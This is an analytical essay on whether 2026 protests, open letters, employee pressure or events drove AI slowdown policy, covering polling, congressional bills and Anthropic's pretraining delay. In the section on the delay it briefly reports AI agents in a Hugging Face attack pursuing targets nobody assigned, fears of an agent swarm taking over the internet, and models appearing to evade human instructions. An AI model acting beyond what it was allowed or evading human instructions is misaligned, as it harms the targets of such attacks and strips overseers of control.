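The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards it, ahead of the government's own arms control specialists. But the treaty came more than five years after Pauling's petition and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments more than any petition could.

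The scientists who signed made it respectable to say that fallout was harmful, and the marchers showed politicians that voters minded. Neither group could solve the problem of verification. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out, and they continued for decades. A training run is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one because it is harder to detect from a distance. The precedent therefore supports the employees who asked for verification tools in "Pacing the Frontier" as much as it supports the people who march.

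### Opinion and Congress in 2026

Most American adults now agree with the campaigners about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

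Protesters can't claim much credit for this. In polling on the 2023 letter, about 60 percent of the public had supported the six-month pause, when AI protests amounted to a handful of people in Brussels. The questions differ, so the two figures don't show a trend, but a majority can clearly favor going more slowly without large marches. Many people also have worries that didn't come from campaigners. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. The poll also came about three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and each of these reached far more people than any march did.

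Majority opinion has not determined policy either. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would help China. When asked which party they trusted more to deal with AI, 39 percent of respondents said neither.

Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI, but by early December 2026 there were three major proposals to do so, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These proposals are closer to the policy lists in open letters, which include regulators and audits, than to the conditional pause the marchers wanted. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September is closer to the marchers' demand, but Sanders had been listening to researchers for months,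 and there is no sign that a protest in San Francisco changed his mind.

Legislators' statements of alarm followed events inside the companies more closely than they followed protests. The House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency" spoke days after Coxon resigned. The resignation was visible activism by a researcher, though neither a letter nor a march. It involved personal sacrifice, as a protest does, and came from an employee with inside knowledge, which may be why it drew more attention than letters or marches.

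### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented this wait as a first small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

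A generous reading of the timing would give the protesters some credit for the 14-day wait. Eleven days earlier, they had demanded outside Anthropic's headquarters that the next generation of AI do no AI research, and Elliot Callender had been fasting there for a week. The wait is a very small version of what they wanted. The marchers in March and July had not asked for it, though, since they wanted Anthropic to stop only if everyone else did.

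By his own account, Amodei was persuaded by new facts rather than by pressure from campaigners. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first essay on the subject, published in September, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet. He also argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones.

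The November essay gives a slightly different reason for the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the paragraph in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before training the next generation. Amodei calls the decision proactive and denies that any incident at Anthropic prompted it. This doesn't contradict the September essay, since OpenAI's incident could have raised Anthropic's standards without directly prompting the delay.

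Employees are the other plausible influence. Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" is the title of the July employee letter, and his September essay links to the letter's website. He had signed the letter himself, so the link suggests agreement more than giving in to pressure, but he did take the phrase he now uses for his policy from the letter. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains how he thinks staff put pressure on companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If recruits can influence Anthropic's rivals, Anthropic's own researchers can presumably influence Anthropic, and by September several of them had said in public that its plans for superintelligence were inadequate.

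Amodei's explanation is not conclusive. Admitting that a protest had worked would invite more protests, so he would have a motive to leave it out even if it had mattered. News reports don't settle the question either. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote that long-standing pressure for a slowdown had grown because AI models appeared to evade human instructions, and Lotz described an accumulation of warnings from executives, researchers and society at large. Protest could be among those warnings, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the others.

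| Possible cause | What supports it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | Amodei names the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down | He denies that an incident prompted the delay itself |
| Faster progress | Amodei names it first, and the 14-day wait addresses it | Faster progress also makes delay more expensive in a race |
| Employee pressure | The essays borrow the July letter's name, and senior staff had criticised the company's plans | Amodei had signed the letter too |
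| Protest | It came shortly before the announcement, with a related demand | Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before the November protest and the fast |

Protest has the weakest case of the four. On the evidence, the marches in March and July may at most have helped to make slowing down a normal topic and made Amodei's "pacing" look like the moderate option. That would be a radical flank effect. Amodei does place himself in the middle, since he still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

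The value of six weeks is also easy to overrate. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, calls his essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. It argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

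### Which challenges to AI have worked?

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* compares 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. In 16 of them, somebody abandoned the contested system or plan, at least for a time. Six have so far produced no more than a symbolic outcome. Those six include both the 2023 pause letter and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike at Anthropic, so on this evidence neither letters nor protests have an advantage when the demand is to stop building advanced AI. Sixteen out of 43 is not a success rate, because the cases are not a random sample. The researchers chose well-documented cases and stopped when new ones added nothing to their categories.

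The comparison is more useful for explaining why some demands succeed. Pi and colleagues, who carried out the study, found that five things mattered:

- whether the harm was tangible and clearly somebody's fault
- whether the challengers had allies and publicity
- what giving in would cost, and whether there was an alternative
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change
- how the challengers framed the problem

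Protests can succeed when officials have a practical way to meet the demand. In August 2020 British students protested against an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, and the government reversed itself within days. The students could point to their own results, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents stopped a $1.5 billion data centre because their town's board could remove data centres from its permitted land uses.

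The pause letter had allies and wide publicity, but the harm it warned of was in the future and its demand went against the commercial direction of a whole industry. The same is true of the marches. This suggests that the choice between a letter and a protest matters less than campaigners on either side think. Google's employees used both a petition and resignations against Project Maven and won. Three years later, employees used similar methods against Project Nimbus and failed. Project Nimbus was a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that barred Google from withdrawing its services under pressure.

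For harder demands, Pi and colleagues recommend building evidence and procedural safeguards first. Anthropic's decision to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access is one such safeguard, and it could supply the evidence that later campaigns would need. The attack on Hugging Face has also changed the first item on the list, because there is now a documented harm linked to a named company.

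### How to find out

Nobody can tell what protest does from a year in which protests, resignations, a cyberattack and much faster progress all happened together. A campaign could isolate its effect with an experiment that randomly divides 80 towns of similar size and politics into four groups. The campaign would do nothing in the first group. Local AI researchers would publish a letter in the second, lead a march with the same demand in the third, and do both in the fourth. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from the form of action, since the messengers and the message would be alike. The fourth would show whether letters and marches work better together, as they may have done against nuclear testing.

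Public opinion would be the hardest outcome to measure. To have a good chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points, the researchers would need to survey about 4,400 people in each group, and more because neighbours tend to think alike. That estimate assumes every resident hears about the march. If only a quarter do and their opinion shifts by three points, the average shift is 0.75 points, and the survey needs about 70,000 people per group. It would be cheaper to count outcomes closer to the event, such as local news stories, new volunteers six months later and replies from the town's representative in Congress.

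*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, used rainfall to study the conservative Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places and not in others, for reasons unrelated to politics, so it could stand in for a random experiment. Places with dry weather had bigger rallies and later gave more votes to Republicans. The method needs hundreds of rallies on one day, so it can't be used on a single protest in San Francisco. October's walkout, with events planned in 50 cities and on college campuses, came closer to what such a study requires.

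Neither method works for a one-off decision by a single company. To study such a decision, researchers would need dated internal records and interviews with the people involved, ideally held before their accounts become self-serving. Anthropic could partly answer the question about its own delay by publishing the date it made the decision. A date before 19 November would rule out that day's protest and the hunger strike that followed as causes, but not the two earlier marches.
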